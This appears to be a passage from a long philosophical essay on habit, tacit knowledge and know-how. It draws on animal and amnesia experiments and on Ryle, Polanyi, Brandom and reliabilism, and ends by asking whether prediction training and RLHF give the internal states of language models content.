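The most recent large test suggests that some apparent habits are not habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues trained 107 students for either one day or three to press keys for pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which were worth money. The students were then told that one of the two would now cost them money. Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for it. About a third of the students changed their behaviour less than the rest, but 24 of these 36 came from the group with less training. These 36 also tended to rate the newly costly picture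 as less unpleasant than the others did, so some of them may have misunderstood the message. In data from two earlier experiments with snacks, the people who kept pressing were likewise often those whose liking for the food had not fallen much, so they may have pressed because they still wanted it.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), by Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, reports that reversing the rule, as in the experiment with mice, works no better at detecting habits in people. Time pressure does seem to reveal them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on the trained response when they had to respond very quickly, but responded correctly when they had longer to prepare.

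McDowell might welcome these results, because one sentence on a screen was enough to change what most of the students did, and that is roughly what he means when he says that reason permeates the habits of adults. But the psychologists explain the change by saying that people can hold a habit back if they have time, which implies that the habit is still there. Dreyfus and Turner would say that the rushed responses show it, and fielders are usually rushed too. These experiments test whether someone will stop pressing a key, however, while McDowell and Dreyfus disagreed mostly about how a skilled person moves once she has decided to act. Different results could still have troubled either of them. Dreyfus would have had little behavior left to call mindless if hurried people had kept tracking every change in what was worth doing, and McDowell would have found it hard to say that reason permeates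 habits if even people with time to think had persisted as the mice did.

### Animals that decline to answer

Some experimenters have tested whether animals, unlike the players in the urn game, can tell when they are likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes tests in which a monkey has to classify lines by length, for example, and finds those near the boundary hardest. A third response lets it skip the trial with neither reward nor penalty. Monkeys skip just those trials where they would be most likely to make a mistake.

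This could be an ordinary trained habit. Answering has gone badly for middling lines, so a monkey could learn to press the third key for them just as it learned to press the first for long ones. Its response would then be about the lines rather than its own errors.

Memory tests make that explanation harder to defend, though not impossible. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Robert Hampton in which macaques saw a picture and had to pick it out again after a delay. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less attractive food instead. After long delays, they remembered worse and declined more often. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys also tend to decline when they have been shown no picture, and it describes the evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories as strong. A sceptic can answer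 that a monkey could notice a long delay or a missing picture without consulting its memory.

Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace avoided this by asking for the bet after the choice. Their monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. The monkey then touched one of two icons. The first brought a large reward if the choice was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the second always brought a small reward. The monkeys picked the risky icon more often after right choices than after wrong ones, although they had not yet learned the result. So they must have used some other clue, and a likely one is how easily they had found the picture.

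Reward could have taught them to use that clue, since hesitant choices would have earned little reward during training. But they could still have been detecting errors. If they learned to link hesitation with the safe icon because hesitation went with mistakes, then on a theory like Shea's, hesitation has come to represent a probable mistake. Training produced the response and also determined when it counts as correct. This partly meets Wu's demand that a failure should count as one for the system itself and not only for an observer.

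Some signs of doubt don't depend on a bet. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult*, found that three chimpanzees' hands wavered more over a touchscreen when the choice was harder. Wavering wasn't one of the available answers, so reward probably didn't teach it. But two competing tendencies could make a hand waver without the chimpanzee assessing either of them.

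A monkey that touches the safe icon is somewhere between Brandom's parrot and John in the tie shop. John could withhold endorsement from a claim, while the monkey bets less on an answer it has already given. Suppose a monkey used the icons well from the first trial of a completely unfamiliar kind of test, before it could learn which clues lead to poor rewards. Haugeland would then find it hard to maintain that only creatures with standards of their own can treat an answer as possibly wrong, unless he granted the monkey such standards. If monkeys never transferred their use of the icons to new tasks, a naturalist could claim only that they learn a separate betting habit for each task.

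### A test for the fielder

Both normativists and naturalists can accept these figures. Each experiment changes one thing, such as the slides or the value of the food, to test whether the response changes with it. This shows what the habit is sensitive to, and a normativist can always call that sensitivity one more disposition. But the findings do count against the view that correction by results must fit a habit to more than the cases it was corrected on, and against the view that an animal without language can only respond blindly.

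An experimenter could adapt Adams's experiment for the fielder who has practised all winter with heavy balls. The fielder would first hold a lighter ball in his other hand to feel how much lighter it is, and the experimenter would then measure his first throw with it. If the ball goes to the first baseman, the fielder has used what he knows to adjust his throw without having to miss first. If it goes over the first baseman's head, and his throws come down only after further misses, his throwing is like the lever pressing of the heavily trained rats, which decreased only when the pellets were delivered again.

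Turner could accept either result. McDowell would expect the first. If he got the second, he might have to concede that the force of a throw lies outside the reach of reason, as he did for the distance at which people stand to talk. Shea could say in both cases that the arm began the spring with a setting for heavy balls, which was inaccurate until something changed it. Brandom could agree about the setting but deny that it was a mistake. Since they would be interpreting the same throws differently, measuring more throws wouldn't settle their disagreement.

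## Whether a reliable habit is knowledge

A second baseman who gets the ball to first ninety-nine times in a hundred has a reliable habit, and most people would say he knows how to make the throw. They wouldn't say that a pitching machine knows how to pitch, even if it is more accurate than he is, so they must mean more than reliability by "knowing how."

Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell" and explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When someone points at a bird, we see her finger but attend to the bird. Polanyi called our awareness of the bird focal and our awareness of the finger subsidiary. He thought skills work the same way. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on adjustments of balance that she couldn't describe. Polanyi could pick out his raincoat from twenty others without knowing clearly which features he recognized it by. A fielder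 would similarly rely on the feel of the ball while attending to the first baseman's glove.

According to Meek, Polanyi meant this as an account of all knowledge, not just the kind that is hard to put into words. Someone reading a page relies on the printed words while attending to their meaning, and if she stops to look at one of the words, she loses track of the meaning. Meek therefore thinks that Gascoigne and Thornton reverse Polanyi's view when they ask whether tacit knowledge can meet the standard set by explicit knowledge. On Polanyi's view, even an explicit statement is knowledge only for someone who relies on it in this subsidiary way.

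In *Tacit knowledge second stab*, Thornton doubts that people always recognise one thing by relying on something else. Someone who sees that a patch is blue may not be relying on any other feature of it. Polanyi filled such gaps by saying that we have subsidiary awareness of traces in our brains, which Thornton finds implausible. Polanyi's notion is also very broad, and Thornton quotes a sympathetic scholar, Walter Gulick, who lists nine things it covers, from automatic bodily processes to moods and background beliefs. The fielder's heartbeat supports his throw, but it isn't something he knows. Polanyi described well how skilled people direct their attention, but he gave no way to tell which of the things they rely on are knowledge.

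### Drill and training

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked the idea that a mind is a ghostly thing behind a person's behaviour. He thought that when we call someone clever or careful, we are describing what she does and would do. Knowing how to do something is therefore a disposition for Ryle, but he denied that habits, which are also dispositions, are knowledge of this kind.

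Huffermann (2024), in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, quotes Ryle's distinction between mere habits and intelligent capacities. In a mere habit, each performance is "a replica of its predecessors". In an intelligent capacity, earlier performances modify later ones, and the person is still learning. Habits are acquired by drill and intelligent capacities by training, and Ryle says that "drill dispenses with intelligence, training develops it". A soldier who really can shoot will hit the bull's-eye even if the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves.

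The fielder's practice seems to count as training, since each throw is meant to improve the next. Turner uses "habit" for almost exactly what Ryle contrasts with habit, so some of the disagreement between Turner and the normativists may be about the word. But a rat's earlier bar presses also modify its later ones, and earlier draws in the urn game modify later draws. Ryle thought that a skilled person also takes care, is ready to notice and correct lapses, and applies standards to what he is doing. The fielder does all this when he tries out a new grip. It is less clear that he does it on the thousandth throw of the winter, when he is thinking about something else and his arm adjusts anyway.

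Huffermann argues that Ryle was wrong about habits, because no action exactly repeats an earlier one. In 1930 the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein published a study of professional blacksmiths striking a chisel. Their hammers followed much the same path with each blow, but the angles of their joints varied a good deal, so the blacksmiths had apparently not settled on one best movement and repeated it. Even Ryle's example of a habit, smoking, is fairly flexible, since a smoker will refrain at a funeral. Huffermann concludes that habits and skills differ only in degree, and he extends the scale to all animal behaviour.

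If Ryle is right, one habit can be flexible in some respects and rigid in others. A fielder adjusts his throw to the distance and the runner's speed, but after a winter of throwing heavy balls he may not adjust to a light one. Ryle would have to say that the fielder is skilled about distance and merely drilled about weight. This is a sensible description, but it doesn't give a single answer to whether the throwing habit is knowledge.

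Ryle also argued that knowing how doesn't depend on knowing facts, using a regress similar to Brandom's regress of rules. If acting intelligently always required considering a proposition about how to act, a person would first have to consider another proposition about how to consider that one well, and so on, and she would never act.

A naturalist could accept, without adding anything, that the fielder knows how to throw, that this knowledge is a flexible disposition, and that nothing in it has to be true or false. Turner would have little reason to object, since he says that habits are correct only in the sense that they work. Gascoigne and Thornton also use Ryle's argument, but they think it leaves open the question of what the fielder knows, which must have an answer if he knows something.

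### "Like that"

Gascoigne and Thornton (2013), in *Knowing how and knowing that*, consider three principles:

- Codifiability: people can put all knowledge fully into words that don't depend on the context.
- Inarticulacy: there can be knowledge that nobody can articulate.
- Articulacy: people can articulate all knowledge, though sometimes only in words that depend on the context.

Inarticulacy, unlike codifiability, leaves room for tacit knowledge. But in the book's *Conclusion*, Gascoigne and Thornton object that inarticulacy doesn't explain what the person knows, so it remains a mystery how a state that nobody can articulate could count as knowledge. They reject both principles and accept articulacy.

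Their model is McDowell's account of colour. Suppose a woman sees a shade she has no name for. McDowell says she can still express a concept exactly as fine-grained as her experience by saying "that shade", provided she could recognise the shade again, at least for a short while. Someone standing beside her would know which shade she meant, but she couldn't use those words to order the paint by telephone. Thornton gives the example of a cook who makes béchamel sauce by eye. The cook knows to stop adding milk when the sauce has *that* degree of stiffness, and can teach this to someone at the stove but not by letter.

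Gascoigne and Thornton also draw on a 2001 article by the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. In their example, Susan points to John, who is riding a bicycle, and tells Hannah, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, summarises the analysis roughly as follows. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if:

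1. there is some way of riding, *w*, such that Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
2. she knows this under a practical mode of presentation.

Stanley and Williamson include the second condition because Hannah could learn from Susan that John's way is a way for her to ride, and still fall off. They compare her to a man who sees in a mirror that someone's trousers are on fire. He may know this and do nothing until he realises that the trousers are his own. Whether a person acts on a fact can depend on how she thinks of it.

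Comparing Hannah to the burning man is of limited help, because he already knew how to put out a fire and lacked only the thought that he was the one burning. Hannah may be aware that she is the one on the bicycle and still not know how to ride it. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical modes don't solve the general problem that someone could know that a certain way is a way to swim without knowing how to swim. If thinking of the strokes "practically" just means being able to make them, then the ability alone explains the know-how. If it means something less, a person could presumably think of the strokes that way and still be unable to swim.

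Gascoigne and Thornton (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and language*, partly agree with this criticism. They think Stanley and Williamson's analysis captures only a theoretical knowledge of practical matters, so they require a skilled person to give the demonstration and a learner with "eyes to see" its point. A fielder who makes a throw and says "like that" can then express everything he knows about making it. His knowledge is tacit because words alone couldn't express it, and it is knowledge because it has a content he can convey.

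Their theory also explains how such a person can be mistaken. Suppose the fielder makes his usual winter throw with a regulation ball and says, as he lets go, "That's the way to get it to first." The ball goes over the first baseman's head, so what he said is false. If he had kept quiet, the ball would have gone to the same place, but Gascoigne and Thornton can say that he would still have been mistaken, because he would have been ready to say the same thing. A critic will reply that his readiness to say it is separate from the habit in his arm.

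This is close to Turner's objection. In his review for the Polanyi Society, he points out that someone can recognise a way of riding without being able to ride. John can also ride without any beliefs about ways of riding, and Turner remarks that on Stanley and Williamson's account John could even be a chimpanzee. A demonstration conveys only that this is a way to ride, which leaves out the skill that most people meant by "tacit knowledge". Gascoigne and Thornton require a skilled demonstrator, but Turner thinks that the skill only helps people to recognise the way, and isn't part of what the demonstration passes on. He concludes that they have relabelled something explicit, our talk of ways, as tacit.

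Turner seems to be right that "like that" doesn't transmit a skill, since no beginner learns to ride from hearing it once. But Gascoigne and Thornton could accept this, because their claim is about what the expert can express, not what anyone can learn from it. A proof also expresses everything a mathematician knows about why a theorem is true, even though most people who read it won't understand it.

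In *Making the Tacit Explicit*, Turner (2012) argues that people who articulate their tacit knowledge make up an explanation on the spot for a particular audience, rather than retrieving something like a sentence they already had. A coach might tell a child to point her shoulder at the target and tell a professional that he is letting go too late. If Turner is right, there may be no fixed "all that he knows" for an expert's demonstration to express. But the variety of explanations isn't enough to show this, since a woman who already knows where she lives will also give different directions to a driver and a pedestrian.

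The philosopher of education Oliver Belas is more sympathetic to McDowell than Turner is, but he thinks that Gascoigne and Thornton conflate having concepts with being able to state propositions. In one of his examples, a small boy riding on the pavement has to stop at every third lamp-post. Belas says that if the boy understands this rule and deliberately follows or breaks it, he is using concepts, whether or not he puts anything into words. Saying "this is how you do it" is a further skill, which someone else can exercise. A bystander can point at a cyclist and truly tell a beginner that this is how to ride. So the cyclist's ability to say it isn't what makes her riding knowledgeable.

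Belas's criticism would support crediting the fielder with knowledge even though he can't explain what he does with his elbow. It would also make it harder for a normativist to deny concepts to creatures without language. Belas finds concepts in the deliberate, repeated actions of children who can't yet talk, so he needs a reason to deny them to a chimpanzee that deliberately tries different sticks on a termite mound.

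### Dependability without reasons

On a simple version of reliabilism, someone knows a thing if she believes it, it is true, and a dependable process produced her belief. Reliabilists don't require her to articulate or defend anything. A woman who recognises her sister's voice on the telephone knows who is calling, even if she has no idea what she recognises in it.

Ernest Sosa, one of the best-known defenders of this approach, compares believing to archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it comes from the archer's skill. A shot can be both and still hit by luck, as when one gust of wind blows it off course and a second blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge". What he calls "reflective knowledge" also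 requires the believer to have an apt grasp that the belief is apt.

This scheme fits throwing well, since a throw can be accurate, adroit and apt. But an apt throw isn't knowledge on Sosa's view, because it isn't a belief. The reliabilist can more easily find knowledge in what a player learns about the world through a skill. Stanley and Williamson (2017) say in *Skill* that an outfielder knows, through his skill at fielding, where a fly ball will land. But he may not know this. In 1995 the psychologist Michael McBeath and colleagues argued that outfielders run so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line, which takes them to the right place without their having to work out where it is. If so, a habit can reliably lead to a catch without first producing a true belief about where the ball will land.

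Hilary Kornblith also thinks that knowledge doesn't need reasons, but he argues from biology. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he treats knowledge as a natural kind, like gold, whose nature we discover by studying examples of it rather than our concept of it. One of his examples is the piping plover. When a predator comes near its nest, the bird drags a wing as if it were broken and leads the predator away, checking whether it is following. A true belief about the predator is enough to explain why one bird succeeds once, but Kornblith thinks that to explain why plovers survive by such means, we have to credit them with capacities that reliably produce true beliefs. He identifies knowledge with the true beliefs that such capacities produce, and he thinks that people have knowledge in the same sense.

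Sosa and Kornblith don't require knowledge to be backed by reasons, but they still require it to have content, since a belief has to be about something. To apply their view to the fielder's arm, a naturalist would have to add a theory like Shea's, according to which the setting that controls the force of the throw represents the weight of the ball. Once practice has made that setting accurate, it resembles animal knowledge in every way except that it isn't a belief. Whether it still counts as knowledge may just be a question of how we use the word.

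Brandom grants the reliabilists a lot. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he describes an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking at them. She doesn't trust this ability, so she always checks with a microscope and chemicals before she reports anything. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks that when the tests confirm one of these impressions, her colleagues can reasonably say she knew all along. Here he is more lenient than Sellars, who required Jones to know that he was reliable.

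But Brandom thinks that such cases can only be exceptions. The expert has a belief about the fragment only because she has the concept *Toltec*, and on his view nobody would have concepts or beliefs if nobody ever gave reasons. Kornblith thinks that plovers, which never give reasons, have beliefs. The objection therefore depends on Brandom's theory of content and gives a reliabilist no new reason to doubt reliabilism.

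Brandom's objection to the notion of reliability itself is more independent. Alvin Goldman described a man driving through an area full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. By chance he looks at the one real barn and believes it is a barn. Many people deny that he knows this, because he would have believed the same of the fakes. Brandom supposes that the fakes fill one county, while nearly all the barns in the rest of the state are real. The man is then unreliable about barns in the county but reliable about barns in the state. Brandom argues that the natural facts don't determine whether his reliability in the county or in the state is the one that matters.

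The fielder raises the same difficulty on the first day of spring. He is reliable if we count all the throws he made that winter, but unreliable if we count only those he made with a regulation ball. A naturalist can reply that the relevant conditions are the ones to which a capacity is adapted. This reply works well for plovers, which are adapted to their beaches. But the fielder's arm was shaped in the gymnasium while he was practising for the ballpark, so it is unclear which of the two his throwing is adapted to.

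The usual example of reliability without reasons is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females. Suppose a chicken-sexer is nearly always right but thinks he is guessing. If he treats his inclination to say "male" as a guess, he doesn't yet believe that the chick is male, and so he doesn't know it. He is like John in the tie shop, who was inclined to call a tie green but didn't endorse the claim. If he does believe the chick is male, he has no right to by his own standards. A farmer who has seen his record can still take his word. On Brandom's view, to call the chicken-sexer reliable is to endorse the farmer's inference from "he says it's male" to "it's male", so the farmer has a reason for the belief even though the chicken-sexer doesn't.

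Real chicken-sexers are much less puzzling. According to figures Thornton cites, a newly qualified one can sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, and one with years of practice can sort 1,000 to 1,400 an hour with 98 per cent accuracy. Reaching the first standard takes four to six weeks of instruction and practice, and many learners start with diagrams that they later stop needing. Anyone who has been through this training has good reason to think he is reliable, even if he can't say what he sees. An adult who learns from feedback will usually also learn that he is getting better, which is much of what Sellars demanded of Jones. Someone would have to forget his training to have the skill without this evidence.

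### Practice that nobody remembers

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of Henry Molaison, known to psychologists as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see the paper and his hand only in a mirror, which is hard at first because the hand keeps going the wrong way. Over three days he made fewer and fewer errors and kept most of his improvement from one day to the next, although he didn't remember having done the task before. In 1968 Suzanne Corkin reported that he had also improved at other motor tasks, such as keeping a stylus on a moving target.

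Later studies found similar results in other patients. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had people with amnesia practise reading words in mirror writing. The patients improved about as fast as healthy people and still had the skill three months later, though they remembered the words and the sessions poorly. Cohen and Squire described this, in Ryle's terms, as a dissociation of "knowing how and knowing that".

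Bzdak uses H.M. as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson's view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If they were right, someone who couldn't retain new knowledge of facts couldn't retain new know-how either. H.M. seems to have retained new know-how without retaining new knowledge of facts.

Stanley answered this argument in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), which he wrote with the neuroscientist John Krakauer. They argue that a skill combines knowledge of what to do with motor acuity, the precision and speed of a person's movements. They say H.M. improved only his motor acuity and never acquired the whole skill, because the experimenter had to tell him at every visit what to do with the pencil and the star. They compare better motor acuity to sharper eyesight, which helps a person find things out but isn't itself knowledge.

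Stanley and Krakauer are right that a tracing movement is a poor example of a skill if nobody can start it without instructions. But a newcomer who heard the same instructions would have done much worse than H.M. did on the third day. H.M. had gained something other than the facts the experimenter told him, and it seems to be what people usually hope to gain from practice. He also may not always have needed instructions. Reza Shadmehr, who tested him many years later on reaching movements with a robotic arm, reported that when H.M. came back he took hold of the handle without hesitation, though he didn't remember the machine.

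Stanley and Krakauer don't count motor acuity as knowledge. They defend the idea that skill involves knowledge by placing the knowledge in the instructions, not in the trained movement. Turner could accept their account of the movement and object only to the label. Gascoigne and Thornton might say that on the third day H.M. could have traced the star and said "like that", and that he would then have known, for the moment, how to do it. A simple reliabilist could credit him with knowledge only if his practice had given him true beliefs, perhaps about which way to push the pencil. H.M. is also a real case of the philosophers' chicken-sexer, since he was good at something and had no reason to think so. Milner recalled that he was surprised at how easy it was.

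### Sharing a way of life

The sociologist Harry Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that if he can ride a bicycle, he knows how to ride one, whether or not he knows how he does it. He thinks philosophers created the puzzle of how anything tacit can be knowledge by starting from explicit knowledge. On this view, H.M. would presumably count as knowing how to trace the star.

Collins denies that animals and machines know anything, although they can do things too. His reason is that they don't share "our social and intentional life", not that they lack self-consciousness or can't give reasons.

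Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people happen not to have told one another, either because it is secret or because they didn't realize anyone needed to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the nature of the human body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Collins thinks scientists could in principle spell out the first two kinds. He thinks nobody can foresee how to spell out the third, though he allows that a genius might do it at any time.

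A master baker's work involves all three. A machine can do much of the kneading, but judging whether a loaf is good enough to sell depends on what people in a particular place expect of bread. A martial artist could win a bout by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move. The fielder's throwing skill is mostly somatic, but he also knows that he may throw hard at the first baseman's glove and not at the runner's head, which he learned by growing up among people who play baseball.

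Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from interacting with each other, not that a collective possesses something its members then share. Turner had already made this argument against shared frameworks, and it seems just as good here. Collins could give up the collective and still say that only those who have taken part in such interactions know anything. But a dog that has spent its life among people, and has learned when it may take food and from whom, has also taken part in many such interactions, so this condition wouldn't rule out the dog's having knowledge.

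Thornton, arguing from the opposing side, objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) that Collins blurs the difference between knowledge and what is known. Collins mostly studies tasks and processes, and asks whether anyone could write them down or build a machine to carry them out. Two cooks might go through the same motions, one following a recipe and the other judging by eye. Thornton thinks they know different things because they understand what they are doing differently, and that Collins cannot account for this difference.

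Collins's view has an odd result for bodily skills. Suppose a circus bear and a woman ride round the same ring, both balancing by adjustments they couldn't describe. On his view the woman knows how to ride and the bear doesn't, although he thinks balancing itself depends on the body and not on society. The difference lies in the rest of the woman's life, in which she can ride in traffic, lend her bicycle to a friend, and be late because of a puncture. These differences are real, but it isn't obvious why they should decide whether her balancing is knowledge.

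Collins wants to study knowledge as a kind of stuff that passes between people, without looking at what goes on in those who have it. He also wants to say that only human beings are knowers. He admits that these two views are not quite "squared-away". His instinct is that both are right, but he says he hasn't yet found how to express this.

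## Whether training gives the states of AI systems content

A computer can play both sides of the urn game, and on a theory like Shea's, its signals would then get their meaning from the record of past rewards. That would make Collins's view that machines know nothing harder to defend, because some states inside a machine would be about something. Engineers now use related methods to train far larger systems, including language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Naturalists and normativists disagree about the states of these systems for much the same reasons they disagree about the fielder's arm.

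### How training changes a network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how the network is disposed to respond to any input, and training changes these weights.

A language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Prediction training uses text that people have already written. Suppose the text says "Paris is the capital of France", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "France" a probability of 0.5. The penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Training then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty and adjusts the weights to lower it. If the probability of "France" rises to 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.51.

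The fielder's throw has a result, and that result changes how he throws. The model's probabilities, by contrast, have no effect on the text, which was written long ago, so correcting the model is more like marking answers against a key.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is closer to the fielder's practice. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the usual formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that people will prefer the first. The language model then produces new answers, and training makes those with high scores more probable. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour.

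When a model is trained on checked outcomes, a program checks whether it has succeeded. The program might run the model's code against tests, or compare the model's answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution. Training makes responses that pass more probable, whether or not anyone likes them. An agent in a simulated maze can learn the same way if reaching the exit strengthens the moves that led there.

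Companies usually stop changing a language model's weights before they release it. If someone then points out a mistake, the model may answer differently for the rest of the conversation, but its standing dispositions stay the same, like those of a fielder who has stopped practising.

### Content from a history of training

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that stands for a language model. It taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, and most people feel that its messages mean something only to the castaways who read them.

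In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to overcome this feeling. Their title adapts Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which asked how the symbols in older AI programs could mean anything without a person to interpret them. Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but one can ask the same about those. Coelho Mollo and Millière find five things that people call "grounding". A model's representation of dogs might have any of these connections:

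- referential grounding, a connection with dogs themselves
- sensorimotor grounding, a connection with images of dogs or with movements such as stroking one
- relational grounding, a connection with other words, such as "pet" and "furry"
- communicative grounding, the process by which two speakers make sure they mean the same thing by "dog"
- epistemic grounding, a connection with a store of information about dogs.

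They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Linking the word "dog" to a picture doesn't help unless something explains why the picture is of a dog, and speakers can compare what they mean only if they already mean something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

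Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of referential grounding from teleosemantics. Their argument for language models after RLHF goes roughly like this:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection or learning kept the state because it did.
2. People write about a world they live in, so their text carries information about that world, and a model trained on the text can have states that carry it too.
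3. When people prefer accurate answers, RLHF rewards the model for answers that fit the facts.
4. RLHF therefore keeps some states because of the information they carry about the facts.
5. Those states represent the facts, and the answers they help to produce are about the world.

Anyone who agrees with Wu that teleosemantics takes representation for granted will reject the first step. The second step is harder to reject than the octopus example suggests. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model is unusual in depending on other people's reports for everything, but that dependence doesn't by itself prevent its states from being about uranium. The argument requires only that those states persisted because they carried the right information. They can still be wrong later, as a frog's can, so the model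 doesn't have to be very accurate.

The third step assumes that the people comparing answers reward accuracy, but strictly they reward what they believe is accurate. If most of them believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour that answer. The same problem arose with the pigeons that sorted cancer slides. By Shea's test, the judge's opinion matters rather than the fact, because the opinion explains the reward more directly. So RLHF might produce states about what people believe rather than about the facts themselves.

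Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that judges make different mistakes. If one is wrong about the Great Wall and another about the boiling point of water, only answers that fit the facts will please nearly everyone, so the facts explain which states persist. This reply works unless nearly everyone makes the same mistake. Even then, a state about people's opinions would have content, since it could be wrong about what they think. So the difficulty is more about which content RLHF gives these states than whether it gives them any.

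Grindrod objects that prediction training had already made the models impressive, so it would be odd if the marginal stage of training that follows it determined whether a system's states are about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive has little to do with whether a system's states are about things, since the cells in a frog's eye do something very simple and may still represent flies. They also report that this later training has become much more central to what models can do since they first circulated the paper in 2023.

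They make a weaker claim about training on prediction alone. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. They think this is most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules. For example, a network trained only on records of Othello games developed states that track the position on the board and affect which moves it predicts. They don't claim that prediction gives a model this kind of content across ordinary conversation.

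Even in the Othello case, the network's state may be about the list of earlier moves rather than the board. The list determines the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated fact about the list. If a scorekeeper writes down the wrong square, the network's state will match the list but not the board. Anyone who calls the state wrong has to say that the board, rather than the list, explains why training kept states of this sort. But the training rewarded only predictions about lists, so someone who follows Shea in preferring the most direct explanation could reasonably say that the state was right.

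Because the account relies on history, it has its own version of Swampman. Suppose a network's weights are set at random and happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained one's states represent nothing, though a short period of training could begin to give them content. This conclusion doesn't apply to the thousands of copies that companies run of one trained model, because training explains why those copies have the weights they do.

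On this view, cameras and bodies matter less than people expect, because a body matters only if the results of its actions can correct the states that guide it. SayCan, a system that joins a language model to a robot, uses the model to break instructions into simple actions, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model, so the model gains no content from the robot. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images and records of movement together, and some of their states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Turner takes nearly the same view of the fielder but doesn't credit the habit with content.

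Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the content of a model's states may not match human concepts at all. Training might have made a model sensitive to features of the world that help it predict or earn reward but that nobody has a word for. They don't think that having content makes a system conscious or means it understands language. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue against the objection that a system trained only on text can't represent the world outside the text.

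### Content from the norms of a language

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) argues that language models have no grounding problem to solve. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out when a bear attacked one of the castaways and she asked for advice on fending it off with sticks. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, who have become experts at fighting bears and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them for long enough, it could give excellent advice without ever having touched a stick, so it doesn't lack an ability. He thinks people who still feel that something is missing are assuming that words get their meaning by being matched with things.

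Gubelmann prefers an account of meaning based on Brandom's. "This is a dog" means something and "tkr br drkg" doesn't, because English speakers have norms for using the first and nobody has norms for using the second. Speakers who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write. A model can pick up the patterns and infer the norms, and knowing the norms for a word amounts to knowing its meaning. Gubelmann thinks the vectors inside the model would need grounding only if they were symbols in an inner language, and he saw no good reason to suppose they were. He relied partly on evidence that models were poor at systematic reasoning, which is no longer a fair description of them. He had allowed that new evidence could reopen this part of his case.

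Gubelmann leaves it open whether models understand anything. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) likewise reads him as claiming that norms leave learnable traces in the training data. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) attribute to him the bolder view that RLHF and other behavioural training bring models into some norm-governed practices. The two claims need separate arguments, since a spy can work out a regiment's rules without being subject to them.

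Prediction training alone gives little support to the bolder view. Suppose that in a certain kind of text, writers misspell "accommodate" one time in five. A model minimises its average penalty by giving the misspelling a probability of 0.2, and would do worse by predicting only the correct spelling. Training therefore holds the model to what people write, including their mistakes, rather than to what they ought to write. This illustrates Brandom's own point that a regularity isn't a norm. RLHF is different because people can mark down the misspelling however common it is. According to Kiesselbach, Brandom's account of norms also begins with creatures that reward and punish one another.

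Floridi and colleagues answer that a system can be used within a practice without taking part in it. A referee's whistle has a role in football, but the referee makes the rulings. To take part, they think, a system would need experience, intentions and accountability. A low reward changes a model's weights, but the model doesn't treat the reward as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it. The people who built, ran or relied on a chatbot are accountable for its false answers. For the same reason, Floridi and colleagues think a model can't literally lie.

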